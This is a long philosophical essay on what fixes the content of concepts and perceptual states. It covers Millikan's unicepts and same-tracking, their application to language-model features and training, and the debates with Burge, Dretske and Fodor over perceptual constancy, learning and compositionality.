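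Millikan argues that how someone found or explains a method has no bearing on whether it agrees with other methods. This is her answer to the possible objection that scientists rely on theories to invent and calibrate thermometers. Ancient astronomers often predicted events correctly for good reasons, but not the reasons they gave. Most people who buy a thermometer don't know how it works, but Millikan thinks they have as much reason as a scientist to trust that temperature is real. Likewise, we don't need to understand how eyes and fingers work to find that what feels cubical also looks cubical.

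This seems right about whether methods agree, but less so about whether they are independent. A mercury thermometer and a gas thermometer might share a fault, which is hard to rule out without knowing something about how they work. Millikan could answer that ordinary experience gives us methods varied enough to make a shared fault unlikely, but then her case depends on how varied they are.

### Empty, equivocal and redundant concepts

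Millikan describes three defects in concepts and the sign by which each one tends to show itself.

An empty concept is not a concept of anything, and the usual sign of one is that it applies from too narrow a range of perspectives. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars told a story about a shopkeeper whose necktie looks green under electric light and blue outdoors, and who wonders whether electricity changes its colour. Millikan argues that he has no evidence that the change is real, because he can see it only by looking at the tie under the lamp. Now suppose researchers find an internal state in a network and label it LEMON, but it becomes active only for pictures from one photographer's studio, and not for the same fruit outdoors, the word "lemon" or a description. We would have little reason to believe that the network is keeping track of a kind of fruit. The sign is fallible, because someone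 who knows molybdenum only by name has few ways of applying the concept even though molybdenum exists.

An equivocal concept merges two things, which shows in judgments that contradict each other when the perspective changes. Millikan mixes up a few of her new students each term, and she imagines someone who has known a Dr Peters for years and then unknowingly meets his identical twin. LEMON could become equivocal through a coincidence of spelling, because "citron" means lemon in French but in English names a different citrus fruit, with a thick rind and little juice. A model that took both for the same word would judge from French recipes that lemons are full of juice and from English ones that they have hardly any. These contradictory judgments would divide by language, whereas random errors would be scattered across both, and that division would suggest that there are two fruits.

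A thinker with a redundant concept has two concepts of one thing without knowing it. Both accumulate the same properties and never conflict. For example, a model might store everything it reads about *citrons* in French separately from everything it reads about lemons in English. Both stores would come to include yellow skin, sour juice and growth on trees. The model could use this information to discover that lemons are *citrons*, but it has not done so. If it read in French that the *citron* harvest had failed, it would not expect the price of lemons to rise.

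Equivocation and redundancy need opposite repairs, and a system can detect which one it needs only if its judgements can contradict one another. Millikan thinks that a thinker who has a concept of a property therefore also needs concepts of its contraries. If you feel an apple in the dark, you don't perceive that it is red, but you don't perceive that it isn't red either. To judge that it isn't red, you have to be able to see that it is green or some other colour that excludes red. A thinker without concepts of contraries could never deny anything, so no two of her judgements could conflict.

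To test LEMON in this way, a system therefore also needs concepts of properties such as JUICY, and of properties that exclude them, such as DRY. It also needs some idea of which properties to expect to stay fixed. Gold keeps its density from place to place but not its shape, and frogs of one species share the arrangement of their organs but not their posture. Millikan allows that practical skills may be an exception, in that an animal may be able to test whether it can deal with one kind of thing without grasping any other concept.

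A low score on a lemon probe may mean that the fruit is something else, or that the picture is too dark to show what it is. It contradicts a high score from the caption only in the first case. Researchers who treat every low score as evidence that the fruit is not a lemon will wrongly find equivocation when the picture is merely unclear.

Our own senses can also disagree. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. After watching a waterfall for a minute or two, a person who turns to a stationary object sees it as both moving and still. Millikan uses such cases to argue that we learn from experience that our judgements usually agree. This agreement counts as evidence because it could have failed.

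### What fixes the reference of a concept

Agreement is evidence that a concept is of something, but that doesn't show that agreement makes it a concept of lemons. One commentator on the 1998 article asked Millikan what does make it a concept of lemons, given that she had ruled out the thinker's dispositions and intentions.

Millikan argues that what a concept extends to is determined by the biological function of the mechanisms that tune our concepts. She thinks that what a concept is for, like what an eye is for, doesn't depend on the plans of the person who has it. Concepts have the function of making contact with substances as they exist in nature, because only then can they help us predict. A frog will snap at a small pellet. We could call everything it snaps at its "prey", but we would then need another word for what the snap is designed to catch. Similarly, we could say that a child's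 concept LEMON extends to the wax fruit that fools her, but we would then need another word for what the concept is meant to capture.

Evolution supplied general mechanisms for forming concepts, rather than one specifically for recognising lemons, and each learner's history determines what her concepts are of. Millikan says that a concept is of lemons if lemons are what the learner has been tracking and gathering information about, and if dealings with lemons (or the general domain they belong to) have tuned her ability to its present accuracy. If lemons and English citrons had contributed equally to the tuning, the concept would be equivocal, because nothing would make it definitely a concept of lemons.

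The commentators Alison Gopnik and Jürgen Schröder doubted that evolutionary purposes matter to psychology, whose aim is to explain what a thinker does now. Millikan replied that psychology should be understood as a branch of biology, with function as its central idea. That reply will mainly persuade people who already agree that the science of hearts includes what hearts are for. Someone who wants to predict what a system will do next may well need to know only its present dispositions.

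### Unicepts and Shea's questions

In her 2017 book *Beyond Concepts*, Millikan introduced the term "unicept" for what she had been describing. In *Unicepts*, a 2025 post on a philosophy blog, she explains that a unicept links all the information, and misinformation, that one person has taken in and remembered about one subject. It refers to whatever the person has been using it to collect information about. Unicepts can still be equivocal or redundant. People's unicept of weight was equivocal before physicists distinguished weight from mass, and someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star has redundant unicepts of it.

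A unicept, unlike a concept in the usual sense, belongs to one person, so your unicept of lemons and mine are separate and can hold different information. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, learned English by touch and wrote fluently about clouds, the sound of a trumpet and the colour red. Millikan concludes from her case that people can think of the same thing in quite different ways. In 1998 Millikan claimed to explain only concepts of substances and warned against expecting one theory to cover OR and HURRAH as well, but her later account includes unicepts of properties, actions and events.

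Millikan uses "unitracker" for the mechanism that does the same-tracking for a unicept. Her terminology varies somewhat. A review of *Beyond Concepts* notes that she sometimes calls a unicept a link between stored pieces of information, sometimes a faculty, and more often a component of thoughts. The book also declares that there are no empirical concepts. But by 2025, in *Reply to Nick Shea*, she was insisting that she does not deny that concepts exist or want to replace them with unicepts.

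She was answering Nicholas Shea, who admires the theory but raised doubts about two of its parts in his *Commentary on Ruth Millikan's 'Unicepts'*. One doubt is empirical: Millikan supposes that people have psychological mechanisms that check their judgements for coherence, which Shea finds plausible but says researchers have hardly investigated. This matters because *How Unicepts Get Their Referents* (2017), a chapter of the book, treats what a unicept refers to and how its unitracker is set up and tested as the same question. If the mind has no mechanisms that do this testing, the account of reference loses some of its support.

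Shea also doubts whether coherence makes reference determinate enough. It helps that the world contains real kinds, which he describes as clumps of features that occur together. A learner whose judgements about lemons cohere has probably picked out such a clump. But people can also think about a short-lived musical genre or a particular shade of colour, where there may be no clump to pick out. Millikan could say that some further mechanism sets a target for each unicept. Shea warns that this might bring back a little of the descriptivism she rejects, since something in the thinker would then specify what the unicept is supposed to be of.

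In her reply, Millikan says that a musical genre is a real kind. Its compositions share many properties because composers learn from one another and some musical elements go together. She says colours are properties rather than real kinds. She also describes two people, Bing and Bang, who between them have met the identical-looking Tweedledee and Tweedledum, and who remember exactly the same things. Bing's unicept is of Tweedledee because its information came from Tweedledee, the only one he has met.

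The answer about genres is convincing, but the one about colours is less so, because Millikan's theory also covers unicepts of properties. Calling a shade of yellow a property doesn't explain what makes someone's unicept one of that shade and not of a slightly paler one. The Tweedledee example is more convincing, since it shows how origin can settle reference when the stored information can't. But origin is different from coherence, so the example also suggests that coherence alone can't determine what a unicept is of. Millikan offers nothing on the empirical question, and she says she is ashamed of how little she now knows about current cognitive science.

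### Training as a source of function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether the numbers inside a language model can be about things in the world, independently of how people interpret its output. Drawing on Millikan, Shea and others, they require that an internal state carry information about a thing and have the function of carrying that information. They argue that training can give a network's states such functions, even though evolution did not produce the network. A heart's function is to pump blood because past hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals survive and reproduce. A state in a network would likewise have the function of tracking lemons if it persisted through training because it carried information about lemons.

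The information requirement is the easier one to meet. A model trained only on text never touches a lemon, but the text contains information about lemons because the people who wrote it had touched them. Similarly, most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but they can still talk about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this kind of connection to the world is the only sense of "grounding" that matters here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

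It is harder to show that a model's internal states have the function of carrying information about the world. A language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a stage of training at which success depends on the world, and they find it in preference tuning, which follows the initial training on text. Suppose judges read pairs of answers to questions about fruit and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then adjusts the model to make the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that carry information about how lemons taste will tend to persist because they help produce true answers, and so they acquire a standard of correctness that depends on lemons. They can keep this function even when the model makes mistakes, just as a damaged heart still has the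 function of pumping.

The example assumes that the judges prefer what is true, but in practice they can only prefer what they believe is true. If they shared a false belief about lemons, training would favour states that match that belief. This may not matter for lemons, since most judges are right about them, but it could matter a good deal on subjects where people are often wrong.

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a more tentative argument about the initial training. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves from written records of the board game Othello. Its training data included neither the rules nor images of a board. Nanda and colleagues nevertheless found directions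 in its activations corresponding to whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc or held the opponent's. When they altered the internal record of a disc's owner, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that because this record helped the network predict legal moves, training gave the record the function of tracking the board.

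Ordinary text about lemons lacks the fixed pieces and strict rules of a game. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that prediction alone probably produces functions directed at the world only in limited domains. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), which discusses their proposal, suggests that such functions are hard to find in the initial training. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) is more optimistic and compares training with natural selection, since a model's weights change under pressure to reduce its prediction error. That comparison makes it reasonable to say that the weights have functions, but these might concern lemons or only the word "lemon", since a state could help to predict text in either way.

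On this approach, nobody could determine a state's function by examining only the network as it is now. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained one. The two would give the same answers about lemons, and every probe would give the same result on both. Yet the untrained one would represent nothing, because it has no history of selection. Brief further training would begin to give its states functions. This distinction doesn't help predict behaviour, but the approach explains why finding a state that responds to lemons doesn't settle what the state is about. It also gives researchers a reason to look to the training data and the training objective for part of the answer.

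In a 2026 post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's states might represent features of the world that help with prediction or reward but match no human concept. If so, training a network on many pictures of lemons would not ensure that it had the concept LEMON, even if some state had the function of tracking something about them.

### Same-tracking in language models

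Beckmann and Queloz apply Millikan's idea of same-tracking to the features that researchers find in language models. They reason that a model will predict text better if it registers when different descriptions, in many languages, concern the same thing, so training encourages it to connect those descriptions to a single internal feature. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They argue that a model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding when such a feature responds to a thing in its various guises, responds most strongly to that thing alone, and affects what the model does. They add that many features correspond to no human concept, and that some, such as a feature for requests to summarise, concern the production of text.

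Millikan's theory supports part of this argument. She too thinks that the point of a concept is to connect different appearances of one thing, and that a learner can do this through language. But she never claimed that the connection requires a single internal representation. She says we know far too little about the brain to speculate on how it realises a unicept, and her own metaphor is a nest of leads that can activate one another. She also denies that a repeated internal form automatically amounts to recognising the same thing again. A feature that responds equally to "lemon" and *citron* is therefore promising evidence of same-tracking, but to same-track lemons the model must also use what it learned under one word when it processes the other. A model with separate features for the two words could still same-track lemons if it passed information between them.

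Millikan also differs from Beckmann and Queloz on what decides a feature's content. To find out whether a feature stands for lemons or for citrus fruit in general, Beckmann and Queloz would look at which inputs activate it most strongly. For Millikan, that pattern belongs to the system's conception, which can be mistaken. A feature that also responds strongly to limes might be a correct feature for citrus or a faulty one for lemons, and she would consult its history to decide. Beckmann and Queloz, citing Coelho Mollo and Millière, use function to explain how a feature could be activated wrongly, whereas Millikan uses it to explain what the concept is a concept of.

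They also stay closer to the classical theory than Millikan does. In their account, a model deepens its grasp of CAT by connecting it with features that are "definitive" of cats, such as being a mammal and having fur, while facts that merely happen to be true belong to a higher tier of understanding. Millikan doesn't divide a unicept this way. It stores whatever its owner has picked up. Knowing that cats have fur helps us recognise them, and knowing that the neighbours own one might help too.

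Finally, Millikan's concepts are for gathering information over time, whereas a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can still use what it learned about lemons during training, but it can usually take in new information only from the text and images it is given. A researcher could therefore test same-tracking more directly than by looking for a shared feature. They could show a model a photograph of a lemon with an invented fact about the fruit, such as that a new disease turns its flesh blue, and then ask in French what one might find when cutting open a *citron*.

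## The view that perceptual constancy marks genuine representation

A lemon sends different light to the eye at noon and at dusk, but it still looks yellow. Millikan treats this kind of perceptual constancy as an example of the many routes by which we keep track of things. The philosopher Tyler Burge gives it a much larger role in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), arguing that it separates systems that represent the world through their senses from systems that merely react to it. Part of his case is that constancy is hard to achieve, and simple arithmetic shows why.

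### One input, many surfaces

A surface's reflectance is the fraction of the light falling on it that it sends back. The light that travels from the surface to the eye, its luminance, is the product of two things:

luminance = reflectance × illumination.

Suppose a white card reflects 80% of the light and a dark grey card reflects 20%. The illumination is 100 units in the shade and 400 in the sun.

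| Surface | Reflectance | Illumination | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| White card in shade | 0.8 | 100 | 80 |
| White card in sun | 0.8 | 400 | 320 |
| Grey card in shade | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |
| Grey card in sun | 0.2 | 400 | 80 |

The white card in the shade and the grey card in the sun both send 80 units of light to the eye. A mid-grey card with a reflectance of 0.4 would send the same amount under 200 units of light. The white card sends four times as much light in the sun as in the shade, although the card hasn't changed. Philosophers call the light that arrives at the eye the proximal stimulus and the card the distal stimulus. The proximal stimulus alone doesn't determine which distal stimulus produced it. This ambiguity is severe in practice too. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr report in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content* that an experimenter who alters the context skilfully enough can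 make a given luminance look like any shade from white to black.

To recover the reflectance, a visual system would have to divide the luminance by the illumination, but the eye receives only the luminance, which is the product of reflectance and illumination. According to Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy*, the leading approach is for the system to estimate the illumination and discount it. Ganson and colleagues describe a related rule from the psychologist Alan Gilchrist's theory of lightness, under which the surface with the highest luminance in a scene is treated as white. Suppose "white" means a reflectance of 0.8 and both cards are in view. In the shade they send 80 and 20 units, so the rule makes the first card white and the second a quarter as reflective, at 0.2. In the sun they send 320 and 80, and the rule gives the same two reflectances.

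The rule can also fail. If a black card that reflects 5% replaces the white one and sits beside the grey card in the sun, the two send 20 and 80 units, the same as the grey and white cards sent in the shade, so the rule gives the wrong answer that the grey card is white. One assumption about the world therefore explains both why we usually see shades correctly and why we experience certain illusions.

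Burge defines constancies as capacities "to represent a particular or an attribute as the same" despite significant variation in the proximal stimulation. Green's *Structure Constancy* distinguishes two readings of "as the same". The weaker reading requires only that a system assign the card a reflectance of 0.8 in both shade and sun. The stronger reading also requires the system to represent that the card's reflectance has stayed the same, so it needs some way of comparing the two occasions. Millikan's same-tracking is closer to the stronger reading.

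### Burge's argument

Many systems respond to their surroundings without solving any such problem. The bacterium *E. coli* swims towards suitable temperatures because heat changes the shape of receptors in its membrane, which starts a chain of chemical reactions that alters how its flagella turn. This chemistry already explains the swimming, and adding that the bacterium represents the temperature accurately would explain nothing more. Burge calls this kind of sensitivity sensory registration. Ganson and colleagues report that he puts human smell in the same category, because it responds to chemicals at the nostrils and has no constancies.

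Appealing to biological function, as Millikan does, would not satisfy Burge, because a system can do its biological job well while being inaccurate. A rabbit that bolts from every passing shadow may outlive one that waits to see what cast it. In the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), Burge says that the job of perceptual states is "to get something right, not to get something done". Millikan could answer that some mechanisms help an animal only when they are accurate, in which case accuracy is part of their function. The rabbit example doesn't rule this out, since it shows only that some systems can do their job without being accurate.

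Burge takes his own standard of accuracy from the science of perception. To explain how people see the white card as white in both lights, psychologists describe a process that starts from ambiguous stimulation and ends in a state that is right or wrong about the card. The same description explains the illusion with the black card. Burge argues that we would lose the explanation if we stopped describing the final state as right or wrong about the card. We can explain the behavior of *E. coli* without describing its states as right or wrong about anything.

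Constancy matters to this argument because it involves what Burge calls objectification, in which a system separates the properties of an object from those of the stimulation it causes. Frogs, for example, respond at least much of the time to the size of an object and not just to the size of its image. They usually ignore a small spot on the retina that comes from a large object far away, and they snap at a large spot that comes from a small object close by. Early researchers had thought that cells in the retina made a frog snap at any small dark spot that moved across them.

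The assumptions that resolve the ambiguity, which Burge calls formation principles, are in his view regularities in how the visual system works. Neither the frog nor its visual system needs to consult them as rules, so the frog doesn't have to reason its way to this result. Burge can therefore credit animals and infants with perception, against philosophers who thought that representing an objective world required being able to think about the difference between appearance and reality.

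Tyler Burge claims that constancies are "necessary as well as sufficient for perceptual objectification and perceptual representation" (quoted in Adams and Maher, *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*). On this view, a sensory system with constancies perceives, and one without them doesn't, however useful its responses are.

This is a claim about perception, which Burge distinguishes from concepts. For him, concepts belong to thoughts such as beliefs, while constancies work automatically and without judgement. A frog can perceive the size of a fly without having the concept SIZE or the concept FLY. So constancy for the colour and shape of lemons would not alone show that a system had the concept LEMON. A wax lemon also keeps its colour and shape as the light changes, and a system might perceive both lemons perfectly without knowing that only the real one contains juice.

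A system might also have some concepts without perceptual constancy. In the interview, Burge says that we depend on other people for part of our connection to the environment, and that this dependence underlies some of our understanding of concepts, especially those we express in language. In humans, that connection ultimately rests on somebody's perception. But his claim that constancy is necessary for perception doesn't by itself show that a system trained only on text lacks the concept LEMON.

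### Dretske's several routes

Fred Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) addresses the gap between stimulus and thing by starting from natural signs. An internal state is a natural sign of a thing if, in normal conditions, the state occurs only when the thing is present. Suppose an animal recognises a poison by its colour, and this puts the animal into a state R that makes it flee. R is a sign of the poison, but it is also a sign of the pattern that the colour produces on the animal's retina. If we paint something harmless the same colour and the animal flees, we could say that R misrepresents the object as poison, or equally that R correctly represents the retinal pattern.

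Dretske then considers an animal with a second route to the poison, such as smell. R now sometimes occurs without the retinal pattern and sometimes without the stimulation of the nose, so it is no longer a sign of either. R is still a sign of the poison, because both routes start there. People similarly recognise an oak by its leaves in summer and its bark in winter. A system with several routes to a thing therefore seems to represent the thing, and not any one of the stimuli it uses to detect that thing. Constancy is close to this within a single sense, where many different inputs lead to one response.

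Dretske saw that this isn't enough. Let s₁ be the retinal pattern and s₂ the stimulation of the nose. R may not be a sign of either one in particular, but it is still a sign of "s₁ or s₂". When the painted object fools the animal, s₁ occurs, so R is right. If R can represent the whole list of stimuli that can produce it, R will never be wrong.

This is a version of what Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem, which usually concerns things in the world. *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor, describes it for the simple theory that a mental symbol means whatever reliably causes it. If wax lemons regularly caused someone's symbol for lemons, then on this theory the symbol would mean LEMON OR WAX LEMON, and she would not be mistaken when she applied it to a wax lemon. Altschul (2015) discusses the problem in relation to Burge, whose account also requires that the same type of perceptual state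 can be accurate on one occasion and inaccurate on another.

Dretske's answer to his own version depends on learning. Suppose the animal often hears a certain rustling when the poison is nearby, and eventually the rustling alone (s₃) produces R. R, which used to be a sign of "s₁ or s₂", is now a sign of "s₁ or s₂ or s₃". The list may keep growing, since almost any stimulus that accompanies the poison could become a new route. Dretske concludes that there is no fixed list of stimuli that R could have the function of indicating. But R has remained a sign of the poison throughout, so the poison, unlike the list of stimuli, is a candidate for what R represents.

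### Does learning fix what is represented?

The answer is too quick, because a list that grows doesn't rule out a fixed one. The list of every stimulus that the animal uses now or could ever learn to use is fixed. And whenever "s₁ or s₂" is true, any longer statement that adds alternatives, such as "s₁ or s₂ or s₃", is also true, so R was a sign of the longest list from the start.

Dretske could reply that this enormous list is contrived. Nothing unites a colour, a smell and a rustle except that each accompanies the poison, which is why each became a route of recognition. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it changes the argument.

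Now the explanation of how each route was added rules out the long list, and the animal's ability to add more does not. That brings Dretske close to Millikan's appeal to history.

The animal's learning history may not make R a representation of the poison. An animal usually learns a new sign because the sign occurs together with something it already responds to. If every new route in our example began with a bout of nausea, R may always have been a sign of approaching nausea, which is a state of the animal, rather than of the poison in its environment. Dretske needs a learner that can also revise its older routes, so that it could discover that nausea sometimes has another cause.

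Learning also does little about Fodor's version of the problem. If a harmless plant shared every sign of the poison that the animal could detect, each new route to recognizing the poison would also be a route to recognizing the plant. R would be as constant a sign of "poison or harmless plant" as of anything else that could explain the animal's flight. If we say that R is for detecting poison because only the poison makes fleeing worthwhile, we are relying on the animal's needs rather than on learning to settle what R is for. Slater's *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990) also concludes that Dretske's appeal to learning and to a meaning that stays fixed over time fails to show how misrepresentation is possible. This failure is serious by Dretske's own standard because, as Stich notes in discussing Dretske's account of belief, Dretske requires an analysis of representation to support a plausible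 account of misrepresentation.

In later work (1988), Dretske used learning for a different purpose. Ganson and colleagues illustrate it with a rat in a maze that finds treats near white walls and starts to seek out those walls. If the treats were no longer near white walls, the rat would stop seeking the walls out, so what the sight of white indicates helps to explain what the rat does. A bacterium, by contrast, would go on responding to its receptors in the same way even if a change in the environment altered what they indicated. Burge objects that, according to our best theories of learning, this kind of learning already requires representation, so representation can't begin with it. The rat has to see the walls as white before it can learn anything about them. This objection leaves open whether learning can help to determine what an existing state represents.

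If several routes lead to a state, that is a good reason to doubt that the state represents one particular stimulus. If the system can also learn new routes, that is a further reason to doubt that the state represents a short list of stimuli. Neither reason settles which single thing in the world the state represents. The argument from learning is also harder to apply to a neural network whose weights no longer change, because its routes may form a fixed list. A language model can still gain a temporary route if a user tells it that "the yellow parcel" will stand for a lemon, but it loses that route when the conversation ends.

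Philosophers still disagree about whether constancy or learning better explains why perception is about distant things. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, defends a constancy-based answer against Justin Garson, who proposes an answer like Dretske's. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, challenges Schulte's answer with evidence from colour, where the way light and surfaces interact complicates the claim that vision represents a property of the object.

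### What stays constant

To use constancy to identify representation, we need to know what has to stay the same, since it can't be the perceiver's whole response. Cohen, in *Computation and the Ambiguity of Perception*, describes a wall painted one colour and half in shadow. People can say both that the two halves look alike in colour and that they look different. If they responded identically to both halves, they couldn't see the edge of the shadow.

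Experimenters can even make people switch between the two responses. Cohen describes a 1986 study in which Lawrence Arend and Adam Reeves showed people patches under different lights and asked them to adjust one until it matched the other. People made large adjustments when told to match hue and saturation, as though the patches had looked quite different. The same people made very small adjustments when told to make the patch look as if it were "cut from the same piece of paper". The study therefore found little constancy with the first instruction and nearly perfect constancy with the second.

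Cohen's explanation is that perception represents two properties. The first is the surface's power to produce a certain state in the viewer under the present conditions, and it differs between the two halves of the wall. The visual system uses this and information about the scene to compute the second, the surface's colour, which is the same in both halves. The two properties are compatible, just as a tilted penny can be round and still affect us as an ellipse would if we saw it straight on. Cohen adds that people can match the illumination too, which suggests that the visual system keeps track of the light as well as the surface.

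Burge also thinks that perception separates the surface from the conditions of viewing, so none of this refutes him, but it does make his criterion harder to apply. Cohen thinks there is no adequate general account of which similarities, across which changes, count as constancy. He also argues that the sameness people report is no better evidence about what colour is than the difference they report.

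Constancy is often incomplete even when people try to report what stays the same. The philosopher Gary Hatfield's *On Perceptual Constancy* concludes that people don't usually attain full constancy for either spatial properties or colour. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, uses his work against Burge. She recounts a 1902 experiment in which Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange black cords on a white table so that they looked parallel. People set the cords to spread apart with distance, so truly parallel cords must have looked as though they converged, as railway tracks do. Later studies found that people who report how large a distant object looks usually choose a size somewhat smaller than the real one, while those who report how large they believe it is get it right or overshoot.

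Springle infers that constancies probably don't have the job of representing the objective properties of things accurately. Burge could reply that a system can have that job and still make errors. Suppose a viewer estimated the white card's reflectance at 0.7 in the shade and 0.8 in the sun. The estimate barely changes although the luminance quadruples, so the viewer is evidently tracking the card's reflectance, if imperfectly. This reply is reasonable for small, scattered errors, but it is less convincing when the errors are regular, like those Hillebrand found, because vision might then be doing some other job well. Springle suggests that perceptual states may be appropriate or inappropriate for guiding action, where Burge would call them accurate or inaccurate.

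Buccella (2020), in *Perceptual constancy*, rejects the usual account more directly. On that account, the visual system recovers a property that the object has independently of the perceiver, such as reflectance, and discounts everything else. She thinks this account focuses too much on vision and doesn't explain how constancy guides action. A review of *Origins of Objectivity* likewise objects that Burge's arguments are too centred on vision. In Buccella's alternative, what stays constant is a relation, either among things in the scene or between one of them and the perceiver. We detect this relation from how stimulation changes over time, and we can often produce those changes by moving.

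The two cards illustrate her proposal. In the shade they reflect 80 and 20 units of light, and in the sun 320 and 80. The ratio is 4 to 1 both times, so a system could detect that it is unchanged without working out the reflectance of either card. If constancy is only this, it doesn't show that a system has separated the effect of the surface from that of the light.

Relations may be enough for some tasks. To reach for a lemon, we need to know where it is in relation to our hand, and that relation stays informative as we move. But Ganson and colleagues point out, in discussing Gilchrist's theory, that we see particular shades, not merely that one surface is lighter than another. A ratio of 4 to 1 fits a white card beside a grey one as well as the grey card beside a black one. To account for the difference, Buccella would need another relation, perhaps to the rest of the scene, or a further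 process that begins to resemble the one she rejects.

### Compensation in simple mechanisms

If constancy is sufficient for perception, no mechanism that merely reacts should have it. Some simple devices are easy to exclude. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at a steady temperature in any weather, but the heating produces that steadiness. The metal strip inside the thermostat responds only to the air around it and doesn't separate one cause of its bending from another.

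The fruit fly is a harder case. It turns to follow movement in its surroundings, but its own turning also makes the scene slide across its eyes. When the fly turns 10 degrees to the right, the scene slides 10 degrees to the left. A fly that couldn't tell the two kinds of movement apart would turn back to follow the slide, causing another slide, and so on until it was helpless. Real flies don't have this trouble. Ganson and colleagues think it plausible that a fly's visual system uses information about the commands sent to the fly's muscles. If it adds the 10-degree turn to the right to the 10-degree slide to the left, the result is zero, which means the scene itself is still.

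The fly thus responds to movement in the world despite changes in the proximal stimulation, which looks like a simple kind of constancy. Burge says similar cases involve "computation without representation", and Ganson and colleagues expect him to say the same about this one. The fly only has to add two numbers it already has, whereas someone looking at the white card has the product of two unknown quantities and must rely on an assumption about the world to separate them.

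This difference is real, but it probably doesn't separate perceiving from reacting. Suppose we give the viewer a meter that measures the light falling on the card. She can now divide the light the card reflects (80) by the light falling on it (100) to get a reflectance of 0.8, without assuming which surface is white. It would be strange if her visual system stopped representing the card's shade because it could now measure that shade better.

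Ganson and colleagues make a similar point about one of Burge's own examples of perception. When we look at something nearby, our eyes turn inwards, and the angle between their lines of sight indicates its distance. For a point straight ahead,

distance = a ÷ (2 tan(θ/2)),

where a is the distance between the eyes and θ is the angle. If the eyes are 6 cm apart and the angle is 6 degrees, the point is about 57 cm away. The visual system receives information about the position of the eyes, so it has what it needs to compute the distance, just as the fly has what it needs to compute the movement. Burge replies that the geometry doesn't guarantee that there is anything to see at that point. That is true, but the distance to the point is still not ambiguous. He seems to have to admit the fly or give up his own example.

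Ganson and colleagues also doubt that constancy is necessary. We see how far away things are, but psychologists don't treat the stability of perceived distance as a constancy, as they do the stability of perceived size or lightness. Burge does call it one, because an object can look equally far away whatever its colour and shape. But that standard is too loose, because it would also count a drinker's ability to detect the juniper in a gin through several slight dilutions as a constancy, and Burge denies that taste and smell have any.

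Adams and Maher also question whether constancy is sufficient for representation. Shivering has the function of indicating that the body is too cold, and it can be wrong, as when something makes a warm body shiver. So the possibility of error isn't unique to constancy. Burge can still say that shivering concerns the body whereas constancy concerns something beyond it, but Adams and Maher ask why that should matter, since the image on the retina is as real as the card. They add that a sphere casts the same shape on the retina from every angle, and nobody thinks we perceive cubes but not spheres. The sphere is a weak example, because its image still changes with distance and lighting, and because Burge's claim is about the capacity for constancy, not every use of it.

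Their other objection, which is more troubling for Burge, is that constancy mechanisms can't correct their own mistakes. If the rule about white surfaces makes the grey card look white, nothing in the rule detects the error. Adams and Maher compare such a mechanism to a window that someone says should be shut. The window falls short of a standard only because someone else holds it to one. They argue that a state can be accurate or inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can respond to its errors, even if the system often doesn't.

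Burge would probably suspect that they ask too much of animals. But the correction they have in mind doesn't require any thought about accuracy. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators, and some evidence suggests that adults punish infants for false alarms and reward them for correct ones, though other researchers have questioned this. If so, a young vervet that is punished for calling at a harmless bird might learn to look again. Its constancy mechanisms would be the same as before, but its mistaken calls would have consequences within the group.

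## The view that concepts are shown by use, not recognition

On the view that use matters more than recognition, recognising lemons would not be enough to show that a neural network has the concept LEMON, and adding another way to recognise them wouldn't help. The network would have to use the information that something is a lemon, for example by combining it with other information, drawing a conclusion or acting. Suppose a vervet monkey could identify an eagle from any angle, by its cry or from another monkey's alarm call, but never hid, never called and never expected the eagle to swoop. It would be an excellent eagle detector, but many of us would hesitate to credit it with the concept EAGLE.

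### PET FISH

The best-known argument for separating concepts from recognition is about how concepts combine. Fodor, in *Having Concepts* (2004), starts by noting that nobody can tell every dog from everything else. Some dogs died long ago and left no trace, and some may look so much like cats that no human could tell them apart. If having the concept DOG required perfect sorting, nobody would have it. So anyone who makes recognition a requirement can ask only that we recognise good instances, such as typical dogs, in favourable conditions.

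People who can think about pets and about fish can also think about pet fish without being taught. The usual explanation is that concepts are compositional, meaning that PET FISH consists of PET and FISH and gets its content from theirs. The ability to recognise good instances in good conditions doesn't combine in this way. A goldfish is a good example of a pet fish but not of a pet or of a fish, and a goldfish bowl is a poor place to look for typical pets or typical fish. Fodor also imagines a bluebird that flies at night. We see blue best in daylight but find night-flyers at night, and the best way to spot this bird might be by a song it sings only after dark.

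If having a concept required recognising good instances of it, someone could meet the requirements for PET and for FISH but not for PET FISH. We could then no longer explain why people who have the first two concepts can form the third. Fodor rejects the recognition requirement to keep this explanation. Similarly, a shopper who is good at recognising lemons and pickled gherkins might not recognise the soft brown wedges in a jar as pickled lemons, but she can still wonder whether anyone pickles lemons.

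Recanati (2002), in *The Fodorian Fallacy*, accepts that recognition doesn't combine but argues that having a concept could still require it. Suppose having WATER requires being able to recognise water. Anyone who has WATER TANK must then be able to recognise water, because WATER is part of WATER TANK, but it doesn't follow that they must be able to recognise water tanks. Fodor had warned that without his stricter principle a person might have RED APPLE and lack RED. On Recanati's account this can't happen, because RED is part of RED APPLE. *The notion of a recognitional concept and other confusions* (2010) also finds fallacies in Fodor's attack, although it recommends dropping the notion of a recognitional concept.

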